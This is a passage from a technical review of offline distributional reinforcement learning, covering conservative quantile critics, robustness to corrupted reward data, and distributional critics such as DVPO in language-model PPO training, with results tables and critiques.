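Ma and colleagues suggest that CVaR estimates vary too much for stable training. This is likely, because on average only about three of the algorithm's 32 random quantile levels fall below 0.1, and in 3% of draws none do. A criterion that uses every quantile but gives the low ones more weight avoids this problem. The Wang measure is one such criterion, and on Risky PointMass it achieved a CVaR of −16.8, almost as good as the result of maximising CVaR directly.

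The actor's objective also differs from the test metric, because the actor maximises the CVaR of the remaining return in every state, while the test measures the CVaR of whole-episode returns. Maximising the mean can work better if policies with a high mean also have a high CVaR, which Ma and colleagues think is true of these datasets.

ORAAC had the best CVaR on the HalfCheetah medium dataset, at 91, compared with −28 for the CVaR version of CODAC. Medium data come from one fixed policy, so the actions to imitate are consistent. On the mixed datasets, ORAAC did worse than both versions of CODAC.

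### Benchmark scores and the value of the penalty

Ma and colleagues also ran the mean-maximising version of CODAC on 12 ordinary D4RL datasets, with scores scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. CODAC has the highest average on eight datasets, and they claim the best result on five of them. Its lead on the other three is less than two points. One of the five claims is doubtful, because CODAC's lead on HalfCheetah medium-expert is 5.7 points and the standard deviation between runs is 19.4.

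The comparison also favours CODAC because Ma and colleagues tuned its settings for each dataset by running trained policies in the environment, which a truly offline learner cannot do. The scores of the non-distributional methods came from earlier publications, and ORAAC used default settings chosen for the variant with random losses. In CODAC's tuning, the best ω was 1 on all the random and mixed datasets, which cover many actions, and 10 on most of the narrower ones.

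Removing the penalty shows its effect most clearly. The table gives scores on the medium-expert datasets.

| Robot | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 93.6 | 12.1 |
| Hopper | 111.9 | 25.8 |
| Walker2d | 111.3 | 5.9 |

A distributional critic alone does not prevent overestimation. The HalfCheetah score of 93.6 is well above the average of 70.4 in the main results, so this test may use unusually good runs, but removing the penalty lowers the score by far more than that difference.

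Ma and colleagues also compared the critic's predictions with the returns the policies achieved on Walker2d in 100 test runs from each of ten starting states.

| Walker2d dataset | CODAC's predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 98 | 127 |
| Medium | 56 | 240 |
| Medium-expert | 40 | 370 |

The predictions are all too low, as intended, but they rank the three policies in reverse order. A conservative critic is therefore an unreliable substitute for test runs when choosing between policies or settings. ORAAC, which has no conservative penalty, predicted a return of 770,000 on the mixed dataset, where its policy achieved 118.

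### Whether every quantile needs the same penalty

In January 2026, Iwaki and Osogami argued that lowering all quantiles equally is wasteful, because limited data leave some quantiles much more uncertain than others. They analyse a single backup of a given estimate from n records. Let f be the probability density of the backed-up return at its τ-quantile. With many records, the standard error of the estimated quantile is at most

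√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f.

Where returns are rare, f is small and the error is larger. The table applies the formula to 100 records from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Quantile level | Density f | Standard error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.37 |

A uniform penalty must be large enough for the most uncertain quantile, so here it would be about three times larger than the median needs. Suppose the ten quantiles from the earlier example, with a mean of 7 and a CVaR of −12.5 at level 0.2, need reductions of 3 for the lowest and highest, 1.5 for the second lowest and second highest, and 0.5 for the other six. These reductions give a mean of 5.8 and a CVaR of −14.75, while lowering every quantile by 3 gives a mean of 4 and a CVaR of −15.5. Separate penalties mostly benefit an agent that maximises the mean, because CVaR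 depends on the lowest quantiles, which need large penalties anyway.

Iwaki and Osogami conclude that the tails should have the largest penalties, but this depends on the shape of the distribution. If returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is the same everywhere, so the median has the largest standard error. If returns cluster at two ends with a gap between them, like the earlier returns of 0 or 10, the median is very uncertain.

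They also prove a bound for a finite number of records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a quantile is below

√(log(2|S||A|/δ)/(2n)) / f,

where f is now the density at some point near the quantile. In the earlier example with ten states, two actions and 10,000 records per pair, the numerator is 0.018, compared with 0.192 in the bound of Ma and colleagues. It is smaller because it covers one quantile of one given estimate, while the older bound covers all quantiles and all estimates at once. In repeated backups, each estimate already depends on the same data, so the smaller bound does not guarantee that the final quantiles are too low.

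### DDAC

The density f is unknown in practice. Iwaki and Osogami therefore train ten critics and use their disagreement at each quantile level as a substitute. In their algorithm, DDAC (distorted distributional actor-critic), the target for quantile j is

r + γμⱼ(s′,a′) − βσⱼ(s,a),

where μⱼ is the average of the ten critics' estimates of that quantile, σⱼ is their standard deviation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. All ten critics learn from the same targets, so the method has the weaknesses of shared targets described earlier.

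The formula also uses σⱼ for the recorded action, not for the actor's next action a′. An action that never appears in the dataset has no target of its own, so DDAC subtracts nothing directly from its estimate. The actor then maximises the plain average over critics and quantiles. DDAC thus relies on the networks to generalise the penalty from rare actions to missing ones, while CODAC penalises missing actions directly.

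Iwaki and Osogami compared DDAC and CODAC on one simulated inventory-management task. They trained each method with ten random seeds on a mix of recordings from a trained policy and a random one. They chose each method's best setting from a small search over five values of β for DDAC and six combinations of ω and g for CODAC. DDAC learned more steadily and finished with a higher mean and a higher CVaR at level 0.1. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without final scores or numerical measures of variation between seeds, so the size and reliability of the advantage are hard to judge.

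It is also unclear where the advantage comes from, because averaging ten critics can stabilize learning whatever the shape of the penalty. A fairer test of the main idea would compare DDAC with a version that keeps the ten critics but subtracts the same amount from every quantile.

### A penalty on the mean alone

A learner can also keep the quantiles and penalise only their mean, as CDQAC does in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025). CDQAC learns to schedule factory jobs by assigning operations to machines so that the last operation finishes as early as possible. It learns 64 quantiles for each possible assignment but computes the log-sum-exp penalty from their mean, because the goal does not involve risk.

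For the safe action that returns 5 and the gamble that returns 0 or 12, this penalty compares the means, 5 and 6. It places 27% of the downward push on the safe action and 73% on the gamble, spread evenly over each action's quantiles. In this respect it is closer to CODAC's theory than CODAC's own algorithm is. It also penalises spread less. The log-sum-exp of the two means is 6.3, while the log-sum-exp at each level, as in CODAC, averages 8.5. CODAC's term is never smaller, because log-sum-exp is convex. It therefore adds a penalty for differences between the shapes of the distributions, which an agent that maximises the mean does not need.

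Van Remmerden and colleagues removed one component at a time to measure its effect on the optimality gap, the percentage by which a schedule is longer than the best known one. The training data came from a policy that made random assignments.

| Component removed | Average relative increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| Conservative penalty | 2.5% |
| Quantile critic | 4.2% |
| Separate network branches for states and actions | 8.9% |
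| Less frequent actor updates | 54.3% |

These increases are relative, so an increase of 4.2% turns a 10% gap into a 10.4% gap. Differences this size are close to the variation between the four training runs.

The penalty matters far less here than in the tests on CODAC, probably in large part because of the data. The random policy produced 7.7 times as many distinct state-action pairs as a set of standard scheduling rules, so fewer actions were unfamiliar. Training on random data even gave better schedules than training on the output of a genetic algorithm, with an average gap of 10.7% compared with 13.1%. CDQAC also uses the minimum of two critics in its targets, so some pessimism remains without the penalty.

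### When a full distribution is worth its cost

Learning a full distribution is most useful when an agent has to avoid rare, large losses. A critic that predicts only the mean cannot compute CVaR, and on Risky PointMass, changing the objective from the mean to CVaR eliminated losses, which had been frequent. The distribution is less useful when the mean and CVaR favour the same policies, because maximising the mean is then often just as safe and estimates of the mean are less noisy.

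A distributional critic brings a modest gain when the agent optimizes only the mean return. The schedules are a clear example because the tasks are deterministic and the return varies only with the policy's later choices. Removing the quantile critic there lost about 4% of the gap. For that gain, CODAC compares 1,024 pairs of numbers per transition, while an ordinary critic compares one. On narrow datasets, a penalty on unfamiliar actions matters much more than modeling the distribution, and it also works with an ordinary critic. Penalties that vary by quantile need a distribution, and DDAC's also needs several critics, but the evidence for such penalties so far comes from a single task.

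None of these methods checks the recorded rewards. In another test, van Remmerden and colleagues replaced every negative reward with −1, so a decision that delayed the schedule slightly counted the same as one that delayed it a lot. With the penalty, the two critics and the quantiles still in place, the average gap rose from 11.6% to 20.5% with random data and from 11.9% to 17.6% with data from the genetic algorithm.

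## Offline learning when the recorded rewards are corrupted

When someone has tampered with the recorded rewards, the penalty must grow with the contamination to restore the lower bound of Ma and colleagues. They did not treat this case, so the extension below is an original calculation, not a published theorem.

### How much larger the penalty has to be

Suppose the dataset has n records for a state and action, and an adversary replaces the rewards in a fraction ε of them. Each record has weight 1/n in the estimated probability that the backed-up return is at most x. Replacing εn rewards therefore changes this probability by at most ε, however large the new rewards are.

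If the true return has a density of at least ζ over its whole range, an error of ε in the probability moves a quantile by at most ε/ζ. Near the ends of the range, planted rewards could still push a quantile to an impossible value. The learner therefore has to clip every backed-up return to the range of possible returns, which makes the limit hold at every level. Clipping preserves the order of distributions, so the argument for repeated backups still works. With Δ as the sampling error from the original theorem, every estimated quantile is a lower bound if

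c(s,a) ≥ Δ(s,a) + ε/ζ.

More data shrinks Δ but not ε/ζ. For returns between 0 and 10, ζ is at most 0.1, so 5% contamination adds at least 0.5 to the penalty. At γ = 0.9, this accumulates to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, half the range of returns. If the adversary lowered the rewards instead of raising them, the estimates can be too low by twice as much, the whole range.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the extra penalty is at least a fraction ε/(1 − γ) of the range of possible returns, so at γ = 0.99, 1% contamination is enough to make the guarantee vacuous. A bound on the mean requires a much smaller penalty. If the learner clips the rewards to [0, 1], the adversary can shift their mean by at most ε, which accumulates to 0.5 instead of 5 in the example with γ = 0.9.

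The calculation assumes that the adversary corrupts at most a share ε of the records for each state-action pair. If the adversary can instead choose any 5% of the whole dataset, and there are 20 equally common pairs, it can corrupt every record of one pair. The penalty for that pair would then have to be at least as large as the full range.

### The error that no method can avoid

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this kind of concentrated attack to prove a lower bound. Their adversary inspects the dataset and can replace any share ε of the records, including the states and actions. They study linear decision processes, in which mean rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The tabular case has one feature per state-action pair. For episodes of H steps, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee,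 with probability above one quarter, a policy whose value is closer to the optimum than a constant times dHε. The bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner chose how to collect the data.

The proof uses the rarest state-action pair. With 20 pairs, the rarest makes up at most 5% of the data, so an adversary with a budget of 1% can corrupt a fifth of that pair's records and raise its observed mean reward by 0.2. Suppose another action's observed mean is 0.1 lower. Either the rare action is better by 0.1, or the adversary inflated its mean and it is worse by 0.1. The data are the same in both cases, so whichever action the learner picks, it loses 0.1 per step in one of them. The problem gets harder with more pairs because the learner has to estimate a mean for each one and the adversary can choose which to attack, whereas estimating a single mean from contaminated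 data does not get harder as the dimension grows.

How close an algorithm can get to this limit depends on which actions the data cover. Zhang and colleagues work backwards from the last step and replace ordinary regression with a robust regression of the reward plus the next state's value. If the data cover every direction of the feature space about equally, the learner needs no penalty, and the error that remains with unlimited data is of order H³dε, which matches the lower bound except for the powers of H. With ten steps and 20 pairs, H³dε is 20,000ε, while the largest possible return is 10. Ignoring constants, the guarantee is therefore informative only if fewer than one record in 2,000 is corrupt.

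Real datasets rarely cover all states and actions, so a weaker assumption is that the data cover one good policy. In the tabular case, this means that the policy visits no state-action pair more than κ times as often as it appears in the data. (This κ is unrelated to the Huber threshold.) The learner then needs a penalty that includes the possible effect of corruption, and the remaining error is of order H²d√(κε). At ε = 0.01, √ε is ten times ε, and it is unclear whether a better method could reduce the dependence from √ε to ε.

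With partial coverage, the learner must also know ε, or at least a good upper bound on it. Suppose 5% of the records are for action A and all show a reward of 1, while action B has an average reward of 0.5. A is better if the data are clean, but its true reward may be 0 if an adversary replaced 5% of the dataset. A learner that reliably finds the best action on clean data must choose A, so it loses 0.5 when A's true reward is 0. An online learner could try A a few more times.

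### Bounds since 2021

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure the total amount of corruption instead of the share of corrupted records. This total, Γ, is the sum over all records of how far the corruption shifts the Bellman backup, so many small corruptions and a few large ones can have the same total. For n episodes from a linear Markov decision process with feature dimension d, corruption adds an error of order dΓ/n, which matches the known lower bound. If Γ grows more slowly than n, this error goes to zero as n grows. If a fixed share of the records is corrupt, Γ grows in proportion to n and the error remains.

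Their method gives less weight to records from thinly covered parts of the data. In ordinary regression, a few corrupted records in such a region can tilt the whole fit. Ye and colleagues divide each record's squared error by

max(1, uncertainty/α),

where α is a constant in proportion to 1/Γ. In a linear model, the uncertainty is about one over the square root of the number of similar records, so it is 0.5 for a record like only four others and 0.01 for one like 10,000 others. The weights themselves affect the uncertainty, so the algorithm recomputes both until no divisor more than doubles from one round to the next.

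These weights depend on the recorded states and actions but not on the rewards, so a false reward does not lower a record's weight. In the tabular case, all records for a state-action pair have the same weight, so the weighting does not change the pair's average reward. It does make the learner less certain about rare pairs, which increases the penalty on them. With function approximation, it also limits how far a few unusual records can distort the estimates for other pairs.

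The improvement over the 2021 results is smaller than the change from √ε to ε suggests. The general bound requires the data to cover only the best policy, but its coverage coefficient contains the weights, which depend on Γ. Ye and colleagues remove the weights by assuming that the data explore the whole function space, but the 2021 method already had an error proportional to ε under a similar assumption. For model-based methods, *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a bound whose corruption term matches the lower bound up to a factor of H, also under full coverage.

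*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dependence on d by assuming that only s of the d features matter. It allows more features than records. When the data cover the best policy, its method's error is of order H³√(sκε), compared with H³√(dκε) for the older method under the same scaling. If only ten of 10,000 features matter, the error is about 32 times smaller.

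This accuracy requires a regression method that is computationally intractable in general, because it searches over subsets of features. The efficient alternative has a squared prediction error of order √ε instead of ε. Tran and colleagues also found that subtracting a separate penalty at every state and action, as value iteration usually does, can make the guarantee useless here, because a learner that doesn't know which features matter subtracts too much. They avoid this by using an actor-critic method.

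### Why implicit Q-learning resists corruption

None of these theoretical algorithms is a standard choice for training neural networks. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested existing practical methods on data in which 30% of the records had random noise, at a scale of one standard deviation, added to their states, actions, rewards or next states. Corrupting the next states gives the learner false information about the environment's dynamics.

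Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, held up best among the value-based methods. It lost 31% of its score on average, compared with 42% for conservative Q-learning and over 60% for two methods based on large ensembles. IQL has three parts:

1. A value V(s) summarises the estimates Q(s,a) of the recorded actions, leaning towards the better ones.
2. The estimates Q(s,a) are trained on targets r + γV(s′).
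3. The policy imitates the recorded actions, with a weight of exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))) for each.

IQL never uses the value of an action outside the dataset, and a wrong estimate can't move its policy towards one. A false reward changes only how strongly the policy imitates a recorded action. In ablation tests, this imitation contributed more to IQL's resistance to corruption than the asymmetric fit of V.

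Plain imitation, which weights all recorded actions equally, is even more resistant. It lost only 0.4% of its score under random corruption because it does not use rewards or next states. For the same reason, it cannot tell good actions from bad ones, and its average score was only 24, on a scale where 100 matches an expert.

IQL's weights also limit its protection, because a large enough planted reward can dominate the imitation. With β = 1, a false reward that raises the estimated advantage by 1 multiplies an action's weight by 2.7, but one that raises it by 5 multiplies the weight by 148.

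Yang, Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on the damage, but it is weak. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, and corruption changes 5% of the rewards by 1. Even with ideal coverage, the corruption term is

2/(1 − γ)² × √(2 × 0.05) = 63,

although no return exceeds 10. The term falls below 10 only if fewer than one reward in 800 is corrupt. The analysis also assumes that the learner has already found the correct optimal values V, which is the very thing that corrupted rewards make difficult.

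### Robust IQL

Robust IQL modifies IQL by rescaling the states so that every coordinate has a similar range, replacing the squared loss for Q with a Huber loss, and using a low quantile of the Q estimates from an ensemble of critics.

The Huber loss limits the gradient that any one target can contribute. In the earlier example, where 95% of the rewards for action L are 1 and 5% are −59, the squared loss gives an estimate of −2. With a Huber threshold of 1, the gradients cancel when 0.95 × (1 − θ) = 0.05, so the estimate θ is about 0.95. The estimate for R is about −0.95, so the learner correctly chooses L. The average of 200 quantiles was −2 in this example, but each critic in Robust IQL learns a single central value, so it has no extreme quantiles to average.

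Like a trimmed mean, this protection can also suppress real rewards that are rare. For an action that pays 100 in 4% of plays and 0 otherwise, the Huber estimate is 0.04, while the true mean is 4. Yang, Zhong and colleagues prove that Huber regression converges to the correct backup under heavy-tailed noise, but they assume that the noise averages zero, which may not hold for planted rewards.

The Huber loss is meant mainly for corrupted dynamics. In experiments, false next states produced targets with very heavy tails, while corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution of the targets. In a test that corrupted all four elements independently, each at a rate of 20%, about 59% of the records contained at least one error, and removing the Huber loss did more harm than removing either of the other two changes.

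The ensemble quantile replaces the minimum of two critics that IQL normally uses. With a single critic, IQL did worse under most kinds of corruption but better under corrupted dynamics, where the minimum repeatedly selected underestimates and drove the value estimates down without limit. A low quantile across more critics avoids this, as the second-lowest head discussed earlier does. With five critics, it can also be slightly less pessimistic than the minimum of two, because the second-lowest estimate is on average 0.50 standard deviations below the true value, compared with 0.56 for the lower of two.

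Offline methods usually penalise actions missing from the dataset when the critics' value estimates for them differ. Robust IQL instead penalises recorded actions this way, on the assumption that the estimates differ more for corrupted records. Yang, Zhong and colleagues found larger penalties on attacked records than on clean ones, which supports this assumption for the noise they tested. It may not hold for a consistent false reward, because all the critics would learn the same error.

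### TRACER

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRACER, which combines IQL's imitation with a full return distribution. The method is based on the idea that the elements of a record should be consistent with each other, so a reward is suspicious if it doesn't fit the state, the action and the estimated return.

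An ensemble of critics learns quantiles of the return, using the quantile Huber loss on targets from a learned distribution for the next state. Unlike the critics described so far, these take the recorded reward as an input along with the state and action. Three further networks each predict one element of the record from the others and the estimated return: the action, the reward or the state. The learner then does two things:

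1. It trains each of these networks to match the recorded element.
2. It substitutes the predicted element for the recorded one and trains the critic to give nearly the same return distribution.

For example, if similar records suggest a reward of 1 but this record contains 20, the critic has to produce similar estimates for both values, which makes it harder for a single false element to control the estimate. This procedure is called variational Bayesian inference, which means approximating the probability of different return distributions given the observed data.

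TRACER also gives less weight to records whose estimated return distribution is spread out. It measures the spread by entropy and divides each record's loss by the exponential of the entropy. For returns spread evenly over an interval, this exponential is the interval's width, so a distribution twice as wide gets half the weight. In the paper's equations, the weight applies to the losses for the three prediction networks and the substitution step, but not to the main quantile loss.

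The spread of the return distribution is an imperfect sign of corruption. TRACER gives a low weight to a genuine gamble between 0 and 100 because its returns vary widely. It can also leave a high weight on a false reward that appears consistently, since the resulting distribution is narrow. The simulated robot tasks used to test TRACER have little randomness, so the results do not show how often it would mistake real risk for corrupted data.

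Yang, Wang and colleagues checked the entropy measure by comparing the average entropy of 32 corrupted records with that of 32 clean ones. As training went on, the corrupted group had the higher average more often, with some fluctuations. Averaging makes a small difference easier to see. If corrupted records had entropy only half a standard deviation higher, the corrupted group would have the higher average in about 98% of such comparisons, but a single corrupted record would exceed a single clean one only 64% of the time. The test also corrupted all elements of the data together, so it does not show whether entropy can detect corruption when only the rewards are false.

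### Scores for each kind of corruption

Yang, Wang and colleagues compared the methods on data with 30% of the records corrupted. The table shows average scores over three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with four training runs each. MSG is the ensemble method with independent targets.

| Corrupted element | Attack | MSG | Conservative Q-learning | IQL | Robust IQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
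| Rewards | Random | 20 | 58 | 59 | 71 | 70 |
| Rewards | Adversarial | 27 | 38 | 58 | 65 | 65 |
| States | Random | 2 | 24 | 34 | 39 | 43 |
| States | Adversarial | 7 | 48 | 34 | 52 | 57 |
| Actions | Random | 38 | 51 | 63 | 73 | 74 |
| Actions | Adversarial | 22 | 19 | 31 | 54 | 57 |
| Next states | Random | 7 | 10 | 19 | 58 | 57 |
| Next states | Adversarial | 0 | 1 | 9 | 54 | 54 |

Robust IQL improves on IQL most when next states are corrupted. When rewards are corrupted, the gain is 7 to 11 points. TRACER and Robust IQL score about the same on average under corrupted rewards or next states, so modeling the return distribution adds no benefit in those cases. TRACER scores higher when states are corrupted or when actions are corrupted adversarially. When states, actions, rewards and next states are all corrupted at once, TRACER averages 25, compared with 20 for Robust IQL and 18 for IQL.

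The adversarial reward attack multiplies the affected rewards by −1. If it affects a random 30% of the records, the average observed reward is 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r, where r is the true reward. Every value then shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy remains the best. Accordingly, IQL scored almost the same as it did under random noise. A stronger attack that lowered the rewards of good actions and raised those of bad ones could reverse the ranking with far fewer changes, as in the earlier attack on L and R, but these tests don't include one.

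Uncertainty weighting also helps with corrupted rewards. Ye and colleagues built a practical version, UWMSG, by adding uncertainty weights to MSG. UWMSG has ten critics and gives less weight to a record when their estimates for it disagree. The average returns below cover the same three robots, with ten training runs each.

| Attack | MSG | UWMSG |
|---|---|---|
| Random, on rewards | 2,159 | 3,837 |
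| Adversarial, on rewards | 500 | 1,067 |
| Random, on dynamics | 1,296 | 1,940 |
| Adversarial, on dynamics | 379 | 2,007 |

Much of the first gap comes from HalfCheetah, where MSG's results varied widely between runs. The plain minimum over critics did as well as UWMSG there (a return of 7,358 compared with 7,300) but failed almost completely on the other two robots. In the comparison with TRACER, UWMSG averaged 53 under random reward noise, well above MSG but below ordinary IQL.

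Later work has concentrated on other kinds of corruption. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) was motivated by the failure of existing methods on corrupted states and on mixtures of corruption. It changes the optimiser instead of the loss, looking for network weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly, on the theory that corrupted data create narrow minima that generalise badly. Xu and Chen report consistent gains for both IQL and Robust IQL. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) considers agents that continue learning online after offline training, with corruption in either the old or the new data.

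### Noise that averages zero

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. The policy being evaluated is fixed, so the effect of corrupted rewards on the estimates can be studied separately from their effect on the policy. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called DQPOPE to estimate the whole return distribution.

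DQPOPE splits the dataset into equal parts and uses a different part for each Bellman backup. For each record, it draws a next action a′ from the policy under evaluation, draws a random quantile level u, and forms the target r + γf(s′,a′,u), where f is the quantile function from the previous backup. It then fits a new quantile function to these targets with the plain quantile loss. As in IQN, the network takes the quantile level as an input.

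Kuang and colleagues prove that the method can learn the full distribution with the same sample size that standard methods need to learn the mean. In their experiments, averaging the learned quantiles gave more precise and robust value estimates than standard methods. This agrees with earlier results for online quantile learning.

Zero-mean noise is the mildest form of corruption for an estimate of the mean return. It leaves the mean unchanged, so a better method only reaches the right value with less data. But the noise still distorts the rest of the return distribution, however much data the evaluator has. Suppose a policy always has a return of 5, and every recorded reward contains independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the estimated CVaR at level 0.2 is 1.8 instead of 5.

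## Minimum and distributional critics in language-model training

In language-model training, reward errors rarely average out to zero. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, often with rewards from imperfect sources. One source is a reward model trained on human comparisons, which has the systematic errors described earlier. Another is an automatic check against a reference answer. Where no reliable reference exists, developers can have the model answer each question several times and treat the most common answer as correct.

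In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) used such majority votes to test critics under noisy rewards. Their model answered each training question five times. They kept a mathematics question if at least three answers agreed, which left 31,209 of 39,000 questions. For science, they required only two matching answers, which left 10,075 of 26,529.

Suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. The wrong answer wins a majority vote among five attempts with probability 0.68. When it wins, training rewards every attempt that gave the wrong answer and none that gave the right one, and no median or trimmed mean can correct this error.

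### What the critic does in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) treats a response as a sequence of actions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually arrives after the last token. The critic estimates V(s), the expected return from the text so far, and PPO uses this estimate to compute an advantage for each token:

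A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the penalty weight of the conservative methods. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely.

With γ = λ = 1, the later values cancel and the advantage is G − V(s), where G is the final reward. If G is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and V(s) is 0.6, a success has an advantage of 0.4 and a failure has an advantage of −0.6. *Start Classifying* (2026) points out that critic errors distort this signal directly. If the critic estimates 0.9 instead of 0.6, the advantage of a success shrinks to 0.1 and that of a failure falls to −0.9.

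At λ = 1, this distortion makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction, so a pessimistic critic doesn't make the policy cautious. In the example with the wrong label, the wrong answer has an advantage of 0.4 and the right answer has −0.6. Lowering the critic's estimate by 0.2 changes these to 0.6 and −0.4. The gap is still 1, and before PPO limits the size of its updates, the average push towards the wrong answer depends only on that gap.

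The critic has more influence when λ is below 1. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens ahead has a direct weight of only 0.6%, and the critic's estimates for the tokens in between supply most of the signal. A critic that has learned from many similar questions can then dampen an isolated false reward. *VRPO* (2025) trains the value model to absorb some of this noise instead of correcting the rewards.

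Many developers avoid critics because, according to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the usual kind is hard to train reliably and making it larger does not reliably help. GRPO, a common alternative, compares several responses to the same prompt and does not need a learned value function.

### The minimum critic

Zhu and colleagues compared DVPO with a baseline they call "robust Bellman PPO". In this baseline, several value heads each estimate the return at every token, and the lowest estimate becomes the target for training the value model. The paper cites work on worst-case operators, but the baseline has no uncertainty set of possible models and does not trim or otherwise clean the rewards.

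It is unclear which predictions the minimum was taken over. *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the group's next paper, reports identical scores for this baseline on mathematics and science but describes it as the minimum of 200 distributional predictions. If these are quantiles of a return that is either 0 or 1, the lowest one is 0 for any response with more than about a 0.5% chance of failing. The critic would then estimate almost every value as 0, whereas a minimum over a few heads that agree on 0.6 would still be 0.6.

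Heads in a language model may also agree too closely for their minimum to add much caution. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) found that averaging in a second critic helped little and attributed this to the critics being too similar, since they start from the same pre-trained model. *CDE* (2025) rewards disagreement instead of penalizing it, adding the standard deviation across heads as a bonus so that the policy explores responses where the heads differ.

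### How DVPO works

DVPO has three heads on a shared network, each predicting 200 quantiles. It averages the heads' predictions at each quantile level, then computes an advantage from each averaged quantile, using it in place of V in the advantage formula. PPO uses the average of these 200 advantages.

The advantage formula only adds and scales, so averaging the advantages of the individual quantiles gives the same result as averaging the quantiles first. Suppose the critic's two quantiles change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 1.0 after the next token, with no reward in between. At γ = 1 and λ = 0, the two advantages are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. The mean of the quantiles rises from 0.5 to 0.65, also a difference of 0.15. The policy therefore receives the same advantage that ordinary PPO would compute from the mean of the quantiles. The rest of the distribution can help only indirectly,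 by changing how the network learns that mean.

DVPO's training loss adds several terms to the quantile Huber loss. A tail here is the lowest or highest 20 of the 200 quantiles (10%).

| Added term | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weighting | Counts errors in low quantiles more heavily | 0.3 |
| Lower-tail average | Matches the average of the lowest 20 quantiles to the target's | 0.5 |
| Upper-tail average | Does the same for the highest 20 | 0.3 |
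| Mean shift | Penalises a mean below the target's, but not one above it | 0.2 |
| Tail shape | Narrows the lower tail if it is wider than the target's, and widens the upper tail if it is narrower | 0.1 |
| Tail curvature | Controls how the spacing between quantiles changes within each tail | 0.2 |
| Consistency | Makes the heads agree | 0.1 |

These terms don't make the value estimates pessimistic. Narrowing the lower tail suppresses unusually low values, and the mean-shift term only pushes the mean up. If each quantile could adjust freely, counting errors in low quantiles more heavily would not lower those quantiles either, because multiplying a loss by a positive number does not move its minimum. The consistency term also removes the disagreement between heads that a pessimistic rule would depend on.

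The term stops widening the upper tail once the prediction is as wide as the target. At the last token, the target is the observed reward, a single number with no spread, so the term has no effect. When λ = 1, every token's target is the observed return, also a single number, so the term never widens the tail.

### The argument against the minimum

Zhu and colleagues argue that noisy rewards make ordinary PPO unstable. In their account, taking the minimum of the critics' estimates restores stability by reducing the variance of the targets, but it also discards high values from which the policy could learn. DVPO is meant to keep the stability without discarding those values.

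In the DFPO paper's dialogue experiments, PPO's average score fell from 86.26 before training to 61.55 after 1,000 training steps, which is consistent with the first premise.

The second premise holds only for some errors. If three heads have independent normal errors, their minimum has 56% of the variance of a single head, while their average has 33%. If each head is instead correct 95% of the time and otherwise too low by 1, the minimum has 2.6 times the variance of a single head. Neither the minimum nor the average reduces errors that come from a reward shared by all the heads, such as a wrong majority label.

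The third premise wrongly equates high estimates with high returns. If three heads estimate a response's chance of success at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the minimum discards the two higher estimates, but the policy is still trained on a reward of 1 when the response succeeds. At λ = 1, using the minimum instead of the average raises the advantage of that success from 0.7 to 0.8. The premise is more plausible when λ is well below 1, because the policy then learns mainly from the critic's estimates for later tokens. It is also more plausible if the baseline really took the lowest of 200 quantiles, which would discard high returns as well as high estimates.

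As direct evidence, Zhu and colleagues show the value distribution of one token, which the minimum compresses towards its lower end, and a response in which DVPO gives distinctive advantages to key terms such as "nucleus" and "quarks". It is unclear whether these distinctive advantages are desirable. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a PPO critic predicts whether the final answer will succeed, but that its estimate often does not fall at the step where an error occurs. Large changes at important words therefore do not show that the critic has valued those words correctly.

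### Results for DVPO

The model trained in the main experiments was Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about eight billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over seven tests, four in mathematics and three in science.

| Method | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.64 | 34.64 |
| PPO | 34.72 | 37.34 |
| Minimum critic | 35.98 | 36.23 |
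| Best method without a critic | 36.75 | 37.72 |
| DVPO | 39.70 | 39.63 |

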